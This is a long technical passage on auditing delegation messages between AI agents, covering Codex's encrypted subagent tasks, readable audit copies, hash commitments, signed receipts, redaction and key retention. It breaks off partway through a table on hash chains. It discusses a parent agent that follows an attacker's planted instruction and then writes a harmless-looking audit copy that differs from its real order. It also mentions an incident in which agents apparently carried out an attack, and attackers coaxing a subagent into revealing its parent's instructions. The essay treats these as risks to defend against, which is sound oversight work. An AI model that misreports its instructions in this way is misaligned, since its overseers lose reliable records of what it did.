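An operator who writes the program that starts the agents is in the best position to audit them, because that program can handle each task in plaintext. In Anthropic's software kit for building agents, a delegation appears as a call to a tool named `Agent`. According to Anthropic, each message from the subagent has a `parent_tool_use_id` field, so the program can match a reply to the call that started the subagent.

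The operator can still lose the text through the design of its own log. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends standard fields for a timestamp, trace ID, agent ID, session ID, operation type, decision rationale and outcome, but none for the delegated instruction. A developer who followed the list exactly could record that one agent delegated work to another, the reason and the outcome, but not the instruction itself. The log would then have the same gap as in Codex, even though nothing was encrypted.

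The fix is to add a field for the exact message and write the message there before sending it. A marker test should still follow, because a filter that removes personal data or a limit on field length may change the text before it reaches the stored log.

### Do OpenAI's exports restore the text?

On 8 May, a month before the encryption, OpenAI recommended Codex's exports to security teams in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026). It explained that ordinary security logs record what happened, such as a changed file, but defenders have to work out why. OpenAI's own team therefore has an AI system read the Codex logs after an alert. The system examines the user's original request, the tool calls and their results, the approval decisions and any blocked network connections, then helps the team decide whether the alert reflects normal behaviour, a harmless mistake or something serious.

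Codex can export these records through OpenTelemetry. Enterprise and Edu customers can also get Codex activity logs from OpenAI's Compliance Platform. OpenAI's post predates the encryption and doesn't say whether either export includes messages between agents.

The telemetry can't restore the encrypted tasks because it comes from the Codex client, which never has the plaintext. Codex's record of a tool call has a field for arguments, but an operator could expect it to contain at most the task's ciphertext. Setting `log_user_prompt = true` doesn't change this, because it reveals only what the user wrote. Pydantic, which makes a monitoring service, tells users to expect `[REDACTED]` in place of the prompt when that setting is off. That word confirms that the export is working and the text is missing by design.

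The operator should search the exported logs as well as the traces. According to a copy of a Codex pull request on letscooking.netlify.app, Codex keeps prompts, tool arguments and tool output in the logs but removes them from the traces so that companies can safely export performance data. A team that collects only traces will find none of the codes, even those in readable replies.

OpenAI has not disclosed whether the Compliance Platform keeps the plaintext, but an Enterprise or Edu customer can find out by running the marker test and searching the platform's export:

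- If the hyphenated code is in the task field, the administrator has the audit trail that the developer lost.
- If only the underscored code is there, the export includes replies but no readable tasks.
- If neither code is there, the export may have missed the session altogether.

The login method could cause the last result. OpenAI requires its staff to sign in to Codex through ChatGPT, in a specified company workspace, partly so that their activity reaches the platform. Activity from sessions that use an API key may not reach it. Automated jobs often use API keys, so the operator should test both login methods.

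### When to run it again

The operator should repeat the test whenever the model or the tool's version changes, since either change could make Codex's tasks unreadable. A new default can also remove metadata. Hyrax describes a Codex change that hid the options for a subagent's type, model, reasoning effort and service tier from the parent agent. If the parent can't specify a model, the record of its call won't include a requested model.

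New versions can break the scripts that read the records. Anthropic warns that the format of Claude Code's transcripts is internal and changes between versions. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its hosted multi-agent feature, which is in beta. If the field containing the code has moved, a script that checks the old location will report the code missing even though it was recorded, so someone should check the raw file before raising an alarm.

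But version numbers don't reflect every change. The empty placeholders in Codex's reasoning summaries were in the data that OpenAI's server sent, and they appeared in at least two versions of the client. An operator that tested only after upgrades could have missed them. Also running the test on a schedule, perhaps once a week, limits how long a server-side change can go unnoticed. The saved results give an auditor a date after which the messages may be missing.

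## Keep a readable copy and show that it is faithful

If a marker test finds no readable version of a task, the operator needs another way to get a readable copy. An audit copy is a readable copy kept for later inspection, separate from the delivered message. It is good evidence only if its wording matches the message the subagent received. The best-known proposal for Codex would give operators a copy but would not ensure that the wording matches.

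### Remizov's proposal and fork

Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, made the proposal in issue 28058, which he posted as ignatremizov. He did not ask OpenAI to stop encrypting. Daniel Vaughan describes four parts:

1. Codex still forwards the encrypted message, and OpenAI's server still decrypts it for the subagent.
2. Each call also has a readable companion field, named `task_message` for `spawn_agent`, with matching fields for `send_message` and `followup_task`. Codex saves this field in the local history and traces but doesn't deliver it to the subagent.
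3. Codex rejects a call if the readable field is empty.
4. The payload of each communication can be at most 8 KiB (8,192 bytes).

The third rule prevents a repeat of Codex's blank `content` field.

Remizov also wrote a working version as a fork, a separately maintained, modified copy of the original program. Its six commits (sets of code changes) add a setting with three modes, which Vaughan describes.

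| Mode | What Codex forwards to the subagent | What Codex stores | Suggested use, according to Vaughan |
|---|---|---|---|
| `encrypted` | Ciphertext | Ciphertext | Codex's current default |
| `encrypted_with_audit` | Ciphertext | Ciphertext and a readable copy | Debugging and company use |
| `plaintext` | Plaintext | Plaintext | Development and testing |

The fork also displays the task in the terminal and, Vaughan reports, labels messages in the subagent's history with their sender. It can't decrypt anything, so the two readable modes work only if OpenAI's server leaves some of the model's text unencrypted, which OpenAI could presumably change.

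A Codex contributor declined the changes, so teams that want them have to run the fork themselves and merge OpenAI's security fixes into it.

The size limit needs checking before anyone relies on the fork, because two of Vaughan's articles describe it differently. In one, the 8 KiB applies to the readable field alone, which leaves room for roughly 1,300 English words. In the other, it applies to the "combined" payload. If that includes the ciphertext, and the ciphertext is a third longer than the text, as is usual when encrypted data is encoded as printable characters, the text is limited to about 3,500 bytes. Auditors also need to know whether Codex rejects or truncates longer messages. Rejection keeps the record complete because the parent has to write a shorter message, but truncation may remove a restriction at the end of the copy.

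### Two texts from one model

The larger problem is that the parent model appears to write the message twice. Daniel Vaughan's diagram of the proposal shows the parent supplying the encrypted message and the readable field separately. The fork also changes the tool schemas, which specify the fields the model fills in. *L'outil CLI de Codex d'OpenAI chiffre désormais les instructions* describes the readable field as the plaintext of the original request. That may well be the intention, but the fork can't enforce it. It runs on the operator's machine, where it can't compare the two texts because one is encrypted.

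The two texts could differ without any deception. A model may make a mistake in copying, or it may write only a summary in one field because that field is for a human reader, especially if the task is long and copying it would double the output. The texts could also differ through deception, if a parent follows an instruction planted by an attacker and writes something harmless in the field people read.

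Suppose again that a subagent deletes the installation instructions from the README, and an auditor has an audit copy of the subagent's task. There are three cases.

When the copy is exact, both it and the original message read, "Read the server code and list the components that exchange data. Do not edit any file." The auditor correctly concludes that the subagent disobeyed.

**A paraphrase can drop a restriction.** The message is the same, but the copy reads, "List the server components that exchange data." The subagent still disobeyed an instruction to leave the files alone, but the auditor concludes that the parent never gave it one. The developer then rewrites the parent's standing instructions, which were not at fault.

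Suppose a parent agent's message to a subagent ends with "Then delete the installation instructions from the README", but the readable copy omits that sentence. When the subagent deletes the instructions, the auditor blames it for something the parent ordered.

An exact copy passes every check in the table below. The other two pass the only content check in Remizov's proposal, that the field must not be empty.

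| Check | Paraphrase without the restriction | Copy without the order to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Is the readable field filled in? | Misses the error | Misses the error |
| Does the copy's length fit the ciphertext's? | May catch it | May catch it |
| Do the subagent's actions fit the copy? | The deletion looks careless, not forbidden | The deletion stands out, but not who ordered it |
| Does the copy match the task as the subagent quotes it? | Catches it if the quotation is exact | Catches it if the quotation is exact |
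| Does the copy match a hash that the server made from the delivered message? | Catches it | Catches it |

The length check works only if the encryption doesn't hide the length of the text. The message in the second case has 86 characters and the paraphrase has 46, a difference that might be visible in the ciphertext, but a paraphrase of similar length would pass the check.

Having the subagent quote its task is the best check an operator can make without OpenAI's help. The operator could use a standing instruction to have every subagent begin its readable reply with the exact text of its task, then run a script to compare that text with the audit copy. This should catch ordinary paraphrasing, but it would be less useful against a dishonest parent agent, which could tell the subagent what to quote.

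An operator can also estimate how often the copies are wrong by running the marker test 100 times, with a different restriction at the end of each task, and checking each audit copy for the code and the restriction. If all 100 copies are complete, the true failure rate is probably below 3% (the usual 95% upper bound when there are no failures in *n* trials is about 3/*n*). That figure applies only to tasks like the ones tested, and it is no evidence about a parent that alters the copy only when it has something to hide.

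### Keeping one text instead of two

In the fork's `plaintext` mode, the log contains the same message that Codex forwards, so there is no second text that could disagree with it. Vaughan suggests this mode for development and testing, but it is the best of the three for an auditor.

Codex's older protocol has the same advantage. An operator can choose GPT-5.6 Luna, which already uses it. For Sol and Terra, Daniel Vaughan describes a workaround from issue 31097 that uses a custom model catalogue to set their multi-agent version back to `v1`. He warns that the workaround may stop working if OpenAI withdraws the old protocol. It also needs a marker test before anyone depends on it.

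Vaughan suggests another workaround, a standing instruction telling the parent to write each task to a file before delegating it. The file is a second text, so it has the same weakness as Remizov's readable field, and Codex won't reject the call if the parent doesn't write it. A hook is a script that Codex runs whenever an agent uses a given tool, so it doesn't rely on the parent to follow an instruction, but it records only ciphertext and metadata.

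Vaughan also recommends saving Codex's approval prompts because, he says, they contain the delegation text before encryption. But by his own account, OpenAI's server encrypts the message before Codex receives it, so the prompt for an encrypted task probably has no readable text to save.

### Having the server make the copy

OpenAI could solve the problem with a small change on its server, which has the plaintext before encrypting it. The parent would write the message once. The server would put that text in a readable field, encrypt the same text for delivery, and return both to Codex. The model could not paraphrase the message in the readable copy, and a long task would require no extra output.

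An outside auditor would also worry that the operator might have edited the copy afterwards. The server can make such edits detectable by signing the copy. Only the holder of a private key can produce a digital signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. If OpenAI signed the text together with the sender, recipient and time, changing a single letter would invalidate the signature.

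Signing the metadata matters as much as signing the text. Suppose the parent tells one subagent "Do not edit any file" and another "Update the README". If the signatures cover only the text, an operator could swap the two records and both would still pass verification.

### How a commitment works

A provider that doesn't want to hand over the text of a message can still provide a cryptographic commitment, a short value that doesn't reveal the message but makes it impossible to substitute a different one later.

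The usual way to make one is with a cryptographic hash function, written *H*, such as SHA-256. It turns an input of any length into a value of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same value. For a message *m*, the server picks a long random value *r* and computes

*C* = *H*(*r*, *m*)

Take an exchange from earlier in the README task. The subagent asks whether it may remove the old sections, and the parent replies "Yes".

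1. The server picks *r*, say 32 random bytes, and computes *C* = *H*(*r*, "Yes").
2. It encrypts *r* and "Yes" together and returns the ciphertext and *C*, with a signature on *C*. Codex saves all three.
3. Months later, an auditor wants to know whether the parent gave permission. The operator sends the ciphertext to OpenAI.
4. OpenAI decrypts it and gives the auditor *r* and "Yes". This is called opening the commitment.
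5. The auditor computes *H*(*r*, "Yes") and confirms that it equals the *C* in the session file.

To convince the auditor that the reply had been "No", OpenAI would need some other value *r*′ for which *H*(*r*′, "No") equals *C*, and it has no practical way to find one. Without a commitment, the auditor would have to accept whatever OpenAI said the ciphertext contained. Since *r* is inside the ciphertext, OpenAI only has to store its key, so the method is compatible with zero data retention.

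The random value is needed to keep a short message secret. If the server computed *C* = *H*("Yes") without it, anyone with the session file could compute *H*("Yes") and *H*("No") and see which one matched *C*.

Longer messages are safer but often still guessable. If a delegation message probably combines one of 50 common instructions with one of 1,000 file names in the project, there are 50,000 candidates, and a laptop can hash them all in under a second. A short *r* adds little protection, since a reader trying to tell "Yes" from "No" with a four-digit *r* has only 20,000 combinations to test. If *r* is 32 random bytes, it has 2<sup>256</sup> possible values for each guess, far too many to try. The random value also prevents a reader from seeing that two subagents received the same message, because their commitments will differ.

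A commitment could fix Remizov's design too. If the server returned *r* immediately, Codex could hash the readable field with it and start the subagent only if the result equalled *C*. Both faulty copies of the README task would fail this check. But anyone with *r* can again test guesses at the message, so a provider that wants to keep the message from the operator would withhold *r* until an audit.

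The comparison fails if the copy differs at all, whether by a line ending or a missing instruction, so the program has to save exactly what the server hashed. For structured records, the program and the server also need the same rules for field order and spacing. *A2A Trust* (2026), a draft specification for agents that communicate over Agent2Agent, requires a standard form of this kind for its audit log entries.

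### Signed messages and receipts

The sender's program can also sign the message it sends, and the recipient's program can sign the message it receives. If both signatures are valid for the same text, neither side can later claim that the instruction was different.

This works best when different organisations run the two agents. A customer's agent might order 100 parts from a supplier's agent, and each company would want evidence of the order that the other couldn't have forged. In Codex, the parent and subagent both run on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI handles the plaintext for both. If OpenAI also held both signing keys, the second signature would add almost no evidence.

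Bernstein's *Signed A2A message receipts* describes a working example of a related method. Bernstein is a program that coordinates agents, including agents that reach it over Agent2Agent. It makes a signed receipt for every message in or out, with a hash of the task's identifier, the message's direction, the task's state, the message's place in the sequence and a hash of the text. It anchors each receipt in a linked log, and a verification command checks the signatures, the log and a separate journal for the task. Because the receipt covers the task and the position, nobody can pass off a genuine message as part of another task.

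The receipts contain a hash of the text, not the text itself, and the text can't be recovered from the hash. An operator can prove that a call happened "with the exact inputs claimed" only if someone has kept the inputs and can supply them for comparison, although according to the documentation the log alone is enough.

The documentation for Bernstein's receipts does not list a secret random value such as *r* among the inputs to the hash, and most of the inputs other than the message are in the receipt's file path or the audit log. Someone who obtained those records could test whether a short message was "Yes" or "No". A company that keeps only hashes to protect confidential messages may therefore still expose them.

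Bernstein signs each receipt with its own installation's key, even when the message came from another company. A receipt for an incoming message is therefore evidence of what the recipient recorded, but it doesn't prove that the other company sent those words. That company's own signature on the message would prove it.

### The draft that combines Agent2Agent with MLS

A more ambitious design is under discussion at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026) proposes that agents exchange signed messages inside encrypted sessions. The sessions use Messaging Layer Security (MLS), an existing IETF standard for end-to-end encryption in groups.

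According to Chapman, ordinary Agent2Agent traffic is encrypted only in transit, and the recipient gets no lasting proof of what the other side's agent said. The draft gives each agent a private signing key and makes its public key part of its identifier. Anyone who has a signed message can therefore check the signature offline, even after the sender's service has shut down.

The signed message includes its author, time, content, purpose and, optionally, an expiry date. Before acting on it, the receiving program has to make six checks in a fixed order:

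1. The message has the required structure.
2. The signature is valid.
3. The author named in the message is the member of the encrypted session who sent it.
4. The message has not expired.
5. The program has not accepted the same message before.
6. The program's own settings allow the stated purpose.

Chapman warns that implementers can easily omit the third check. Suppose agent A once signed "Delete the old backups" for a group of agents, and agent B sends that message to a new member. A's signature is still valid, but A didn't send it this time. The fifth check wouldn't catch this, because the new member has never seen the message. The third check would reject it, because the session identifies B as the sender.

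Under the draft, the operators at each end hold the keys and can read the messages between them, as with Codex's encrypted channels to remote machines. The draft also lets them keep each message with its signature, which is useful for audit. An operator of Codex has no key to the delegation messages, so wrapping Codex's traffic in MLS would not make those messages readable.

The draft could hinder audits because it forbids recipients to keep content after it expires unless a separate legal obligation requires them to. If a sender sets an expiry of one hour, an operator with no such obligation has to delete the evidence after an hour. Companies that want to audit each other's agents would need to agree on longer expiry times in advance.

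The signatures also have limits. A stolen key lets a thief join sessions and sign false instructions, because the draft deliberately uses one key for both. A recipient can decrypt a message and ignore its stated purpose, though the signed record would help show that it broke the terms. A message with a valid signature can still exploit a bug in the receiving program. When Chapman ran tests written from the specification, the existing implementation ignored the shorter of two expiry times, so a sender could keep a short-lived message valid indefinitely.

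The draft is an individual proposal that the IETF has not adopted. Version 03, dated 1 August 2026, is intended for experimental status and expires on 2 February 2027. Chapman reports an open-source implementation in a small public network and successful tests between separate processes, including one with three agents. But the group sessions exist only in that implementation. An operator can borrow the design for agents it runs itself, but can't yet expect vendors to support it.

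### Whom the operator still has to trust

None of these methods removes the need for trust, but they differ in who has to be trusted and for what.

| Design | Whom the operator has to trust |
|---|---|
| Parent writes a separate readable field | The parent model, to write the same text twice |
| Codex forwards and stores one plaintext message | The provider, to give the subagent's model the text that Codex forwarded |
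| Server copies the text before encrypting it | The provider, to copy the text it actually delivers |
| Server returns a commitment | The provider, to commit to the text it delivers and to open the commitment when asked |
| Sender and recipient both sign | Whoever controls the two keys, not to sign a false text together |

Operators have more reason to trust a copy of a message made by the provider's server than one repeated by a model. A copying routine does the same thing every time and OpenAI's engineers can test it, whereas a language model may behave differently on the one task that matters. OpenAI also already handles every message in plaintext, so operators don't have to trust anyone new. With remote attestation of the copying program, they would have to take less on faith.

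Unlike the server's copy, the commitment can be read only if OpenAI opens it. OpenAI could refuse, or could have deleted the key by the time someone asks. The operator would then have proof that a fixed message existed but no way to read it. A contract requiring OpenAI to keep its keys for the audit period and open messages within a set number of days would be as important as the mathematics.

### Does a readable copy give away the provider's methods?

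A provider may object that any readable copy exposes its methods and helps competitors distill its models. The objection has some merit for a copy made by the server, since every customer would receive one.

But the encryption may not be keeping that text from competitors. If Remizov's fork works as Vaughan describes, a customer can get a readable version of each task by giving the model another field to fill in. A competitor can do the same, and an occasional paraphrase matters much less to a competitor than to an auditor. Declining to provide an official copy therefore denies auditors assurance that the text is exact, which the fork can't give them. OpenAI could train its models to leave such fields blank, but then neither competitors nor auditors could use them to read the tasks.

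Vaughan suggests a different reason for secrecy, which is to stop an attacker from tricking a subagent into revealing its parent's instructions. The encryption doesn't prevent this, because the subagent's model reads the plaintext. An attacker who can manipulate the subagent can ask for that text whether or not Codex keeps an audit copy.

OpenAI keeps telemetry so that it can audit its own agents, which makes it hard to argue that customers with the same responsibilities can manage without it. This doesn't oblige OpenAI to give customers the same access, because sharing the telemetry outside the company could reveal its methods.

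A provider that still objects can use commitments as a compromise. Nothing readable leaves the server during normal work, and the provider opens only the messages needed for an audit. If a customer's agents exchange 10,000 messages in a year and five are disputed, the provider reveals only those five.

It could reveal even less by committing to each sentence separately. For the README task, the server would compute

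*C*<sub>1</sub> = *H*(*r*<sub>1</sub>, "Read the server code and list the components that exchange data.")

*C*<sub>2</sub> = *H*(*r*<sub>2</sub>, "Do not edit any file.")

and sign the two values together, in order. In a dispute about the deletion, OpenAI could open *C*<sub>2</sub> and keep the first sentence sealed. The auditor would know that the message had two sentences and that one was still hidden.

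The hidden sentence could change the meaning of the visible one, though. "Do not edit any file" means something else if the sentence before it is "Ignore the following rule". An auditor who gets only part of a message should be able to ask for the rest, or have someone independent read the whole message and confirm that nothing in it changes the auditor's conclusion.

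## Limit who can read the copy and for how long

An operator's faithful copy of every delegation message is worth stealing, because agents pass on whatever they come across, including secrets that nobody typed into the conversation. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs `ps`, which lists running programs. The listing includes the full command that started an experiment, with an access key for an Azure OpenAI service inside it. The key then stays in the conversation for every later turn, and a parent agent can copy it into a subagent's task.

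BoostSecurity, a security vendor, documents a tool that searches the standard folders of Codex, Claude Code and two other agents for exposed secrets, and an intruder could search the same folders. Moving every developer's copies to one protected archive removes them from the laptops but creates a bigger target. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites a 2024 incident in which Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to stored customer secrets and told the affected users to replace their credentials, although nobody had established that the intruder had taken all the secrets.

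El Yagoubi and colleagues set a stricter rule for logs than for messages in their AgentLeak tests. An agent may need a patient's name to do its job, but that doesn't justify writing the name to a log. Keeping a copy of every message breaks this rule unless the operator removes such details first.

### Redaction before storage

AWS advises customers to redact personal data from logs before storing them, because every later use of a stored log raises a data protection concern. A redaction program can match patterns, such as the format of an email address, or use a model that recognises names and other details from context.

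*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested redaction with and without a model on 100 synthetic résumés containing 900 pieces of personal data. Pattern matching, plus a rule for the name of the résumé's owner, caught 800 of them (88.9%). The 100 misses were all names of referees, which have no fixed format and had not been given to the system in advance. Adding a model caught all 900, and the fastest such design took about 13 milliseconds per résumé.

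This is close to a best case, because the résumés were short, shared one layout and drew on only five referees' names, and the researchers had stopped the model from treating "pallet jack" as a person. Presidio, a Microsoft tool, was among the designs with a perfect score, but it did far worse when *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages with 51 types of personal data. The F1 score in the table combines the share of real items a detector found with the share of its findings that were correct, and 1 is perfect.

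| Detector | F1 score | Share of the most sensitive items found |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 7% |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 77% |

The most sensitive items include religion, health and criminal records. Vats and colleagues caution that synthetic text may state such facts more plainly than real text does, which would make the language models look better than they are.

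People also disagree about what to redact. In *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), 85 participants redacted documents that the researchers had already labelled. They agreed with 89.4% of the labels for text that is always sensitive, but with only 47.7% of those for text whose sensitivity depends on context, such as financial details in an internal memo. If an operator doesn't write its own rule for such cases, its redaction program will apply someone else's.

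The two best detectors in the table are hosted models, so the operator has to send the unredacted text to their provider to use them. Privacy Filter is small enough to run on a laptop. OpenAI (2026) warns in the model card that the filter can miss credentials that are in new formats or split across other text, and can flag harmless hashes as secrets. An audit log may contain many hashes, so the operator should run the filter on the message text but not on the hash fields.

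Many teams already use scanners to find credentials in source code. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) tested three scanners on ten types of credential. Gitleaks found 80% or 90%, depending on how realistic the fake credentials were. TruffleHog, which looks for credentials that belong together, found 60%, but it reached 83% in a separate test with a realistic settings file. Mishra, who wrote the third scanner, says the results don't support a ranking.

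Mishra found that version 8.21.2 of Gitleaks missed six types of credential, including AWS access keys, when a comma or closing bracket came straight after them. This matters particularly for delegation messages, because such punctuation is rare at the end of a line in a settings file but common in prose, as in "Use [key], then restart the server". *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) makes the broader point that existing detectors are designed to find secrets in code, while agents also carry them in written instructions and printed output.

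An operator can measure its own error rate by planting fake names and credentials in 100 delegation messages, some followed by commas, and counting how many reach the stored copy. Some probably will, so the copy still needs protection.

### What a placeholder has to preserve

Redaction can also remove the evidence. Suppose a parent agent tells a subagent, "Email the draft to Jonas Weber. Do not copy Lena Fischer." The subagent sends the draft to both.

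| Version | Delegation message | Recipients in the tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Email the draft to Jonas Weber. Do not copy Lena Fischer. | Jonas Weber, Lena Fischer |
| Names deleted | Email the draft to `[REDACTED]`. Do not copy `[REDACTED]`. | `[REDACTED]`, `[REDACTED]` |
| Consistent placeholders | Email the draft to `[PERSON_1]`. Do not copy `[PERSON_2]`. | `[PERSON_1]`, `[PERSON_2]` |

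If the names are deleted, an auditor can see that the draft went to two people but not whether one of them was the person the parent had excluded. Replacing each name with its own placeholder throughout lets the auditor see the breach without learning either name. If the user's prompt has the same placeholders, the auditor can also check whether the parent passed on the right names.

Labeling the same person consistently is hard. In Yashwant and colleagues' scheme, "ANDRE KOWALCZYK" and "Andre Kowalczyk" get the same number, but "Andre" alone gets a different one. If the tool call in the example lists Fischer's email address instead of her name, the program will label it `[EMAIL_ADDRESS_1]`, and the auditor won't see that it belongs to `[PERSON_2]`. A staff directory that links names to addresses would let the program restore that connection.

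Several programs may write to the same log, and they all need to choose the same placeholder. Xia and Park derive it with a keyed hash, which gives the same result only to someone with the same key:

*id* = HMAC<sub>*k*</sub>(type, value)

Here *k* is a secret key that changes with each session, so "Lena Fischer" has the same identifier throughout a session and a different one in the next. An auditor who suspects that `[PERSON_2]` is Fischer can ask the key holder to compute the identifier for her name and compare the two. But the key holder could do the same for every name in the staff directory, so the key needs as much protection as the names.

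A placeholder should also keep any structure the auditor will need. Xia and Park rewrite `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` as `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`. This hides Alice, Bob and the company, but still shows that the file was a PDF in the legal folder. An auditor could check the path against a rule that agents must not open legal files.

Xia and Park tested how well four models could work from redacted transcripts. With generic redaction, the models completed 2.5% of 200 tasks. Simple typed placeholders raised this to 20.5–38.5%, and structured placeholders raised it to 89.5–100%. The test involved models acting on the text, but people auditing it also need to know which file or person a command referred to.

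Their method replaces credentials with realistic fakes so that the model's commands still work, but this is unsuitable for an audit log because an auditor could mistake a fake for a credential the agent used. A label such as `[AWS_KEY_1]` is safer, provided the program catches the whole key. In their tests, simple placeholders left 23.5% of 852 planted credentials exposed because enough fragments survived elsewhere to reconstruct them.

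Redaction has little effect on some audits. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) tests a method for working out which agent wrote which part of a text, and replacing names and addresses with placeholders barely changed the method's accuracy. But redaction changes the text's hash, so the operator has to check the copy against the delivered message before redacting it.

### Encryption under the operator's own key

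The operator can encrypt the redacted copy so that the machine that writes it can't read it back. This takes two layers of keys.

1. When a session starts, the logging program generates a random data key, *K*.
2. It encrypts each redacted message with *K*.
3. It encrypts *K* with the operator's public key, a step called wrapping. The matching private key, the master key, stays in the operator's key-management service.
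4. It stores the wrapped key beside the messages and erases *K* when the session ends.
5. To read the session later, an auditor asks the service to unwrap *K*, and the service logs the request.

Someone who obtains *K* can read only one session. Someone who steals the developer's laptop after the session gets the wrapped key but not the master key. This protects the messages only if the laptop doesn't also hold them in an unencrypted session file, so the operator has to delete or encrypt that file.

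Developers and auditors should have separate keys because they need different information. A developer checking whether the parent agent forbade an edit can work from the text with placeholders. The program can encrypt the table that matches placeholders to names with another data key, which only the audit master key can unwrap. It shouldn't store credential values, since an auditor only needs to know which credential an agent used.

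AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* recommends separate keys for each trust zone (a group of agents that trust one another) for a similar reason. If a key leaks, it exposes only one zone. It also recommends alarms for unusual use of signing keys. Similar alarms can cover reading. For example, one should go off when a developer's account unwraps 500 sessions in one night.

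For the table of names, the operator may want to require two people. Let *N* be the table's data key for one session. The program generates a random string *S*<sub>1</sub> of the same length and computes

*S*<sub>2</sub> = *N* ⊕ *S*<sub>1</sub>

The ⊕ operation compares the two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The program wraps *S*<sub>1</sub> for, say, a compliance officer and *S*<sub>2</sub> for an engineering manager, and keeps no other copy of *N*. Either share alone reveals nothing about *N*. Together they give *N* = *S*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *S*<sub>2</sub>, which opens the table for that session only. If either person loses their private key, nobody can open the table again, so a scheme in which any two of three people can recover *N* is more practical.

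A key-management service can instead require two approvals before it unwraps a key. This is easier to run, but an administrator who can change the approval rule without anyone else's consent can bypass it.

Only OpenAI holds the key to Codex's encrypted delegation messages, so the operator can't give a developer limited access or renew the key. The operator can delete its own ciphertext, but if there are copies elsewhere, it has to rely on OpenAI to destroy the key.

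An outside auditor may be wary of relying on an operator's key too, because an operator under investigation could destroy it. To guard against this, the program can wrap *K* a second time, with the auditor's public key, when the session starts. The auditor could then read the session without the operator's help, so this suits an auditor whose contract limits when it may do so.

### One product's compromise

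TrueWatch's *obs-agent Message Link Encryption* describes a commercial product that encrypts messages to and from agents but keeps a readable history for the operator. People send requests to a server called Beak, which passes them to an agent on a machine the customer runs. Beak and the agent each hold a private key for decrypting the messages they receive. Someone who intercepts the connection sees ciphertext and routing details. Beak decrypts the agent's replies and tool calls and stores them as plaintext for search and audit.

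TrueWatch says this isn't full end-to-end encryption, because Beak can read everything. An operator that runs Beak itself therefore keeps its audit trail, as with Codex's encrypted channels to remote machines. But the stored history is readable and needs its own protection, because encrypting the link doesn't protect it.

Beak replaces keys in stages that an operator with an encrypted archive could also follow. A new key is "active", and Beak uses it for new messages. The old key becomes "decrypt only", so it still opens earlier messages, and later "retired", when Beak stops using it for ordinary messages. An operator with an encrypted archive could then destroy the key. In Beak, retiring a key deletes none of the history, because the history is already in plaintext.

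### Deletion by destroying a key

Deleting an old message from every backup is slow and easy to get wrong. If the messages are encrypted, the operator can destroy the key instead, and every copy of the ciphertext becomes unreadable at once.

Destroying one session's wrapped key may not be enough, because a backup may hold another copy that the master key can still unwrap. A more reliable method is to use a new master key each month and destroy it when that month's messages expire. Before destroying a master key, the operator has to unwrap the data keys for any sessions in dispute and wrap them again under a key that expires later. Destroying keys doesn't erase plaintext that someone has exported to a spreadsheet or pasted into an email.

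*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises and records agents' actions, clears the encrypted content from each row when the retention period ends. It keeps the rest of the row, so a reader can still see that a decision took place and what its outcome was. The paper calls this crypto-erasure, although the system removes the ciphertext rather than the key, and copies in backups would need to be handled separately.

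If the operator keeps a plain hash of a short message after deleting the text, someone could recover the message by guessing. The program should hash the message together with a secret random value, as in a cryptographic commitment, and destroy that value along with the text. However, if an old copy of the message turns up later, nobody can check it against the hash.

### A retention schedule

AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. These periods depend on the log's purpose, so a compliance log that includes delegation messages would keep their full text for years. An operator can keep less personal data by also basing the periods on content. The schedule below is an example for an ordinary coding agent. The EU AI Act would also require a high-risk system's automatic logs to be kept for at least six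 months.

| Record | Who can open it | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Message text with placeholders, for debugging | Developers on the project | 14 days |
| Message text with placeholders, for audit | The auditor | 180 days after the end of the month |
| Table of names behind the placeholders | Two people together | 180 days after the end of the month |
| Metadata, file changes and hashes | The auditor and the security team | 3 years |

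Metadata can contain personal data too. A parent agent may name a task `email_lena_fischer`, so the redaction program has to cover task names as well as messages.

Before adopting a schedule, the operator should test it against a failure that someone discovers late. Suppose a subagent deletes the installation instructions from a README on 3 March, and the first customer who needs them complains on 29 October, 240 days later. The operator destroyed the March key on 27 September, so it can no longer decrypt the traces that would show what happened.

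The surviving metadata shows that `/root` started the subagent and sent it one 86-character message. The file-change record shows that the subagent deleted the instructions, but nobody can now establish whether `/root` ordered or forbade the deletion.

Keeping all text for a year would solve this case, but the operator would hold everyone's messages for six more months. The operator could hold less by starting the 180 days when the software is released instead of when the agent runs, since customers can't report a fault before they have the product. If the README went out in a release on 1 June, the text would be kept until 28 November. The operator could also keep the text longer for sessions in which an agent deletes files or uses a credential, but that helps only with failures someone anticipated.

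Past incidents are a better basis for choosing a retention period than a round number. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI first saw an agents' message board 55 days before it discovered that its agents had carried out the attack. By then, the earliest messages would have been deleted under a 30-day retention period but not under a 90-day one. An operator can list its own incidents, note how long each took to discover, and choose a period that covers nearly all of them.

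### A chain of hashes over three records

Encryption doesn't stop someone with write access from replacing one record with another. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. For each record *R*<sub>*i*</sub>, the logging program computes

*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *i*, *R*<sub>*i*</sub>)

where *H* is a hash function as before, *i* is the record's number and *h*<sub>0</sub> is a fixed starting value. Each chain value therefore depends on every record before it. The four-character values below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

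| Number | Record | Chain value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `/root` sent `agent_a` a task, with a hash of its text | `3f9a` |
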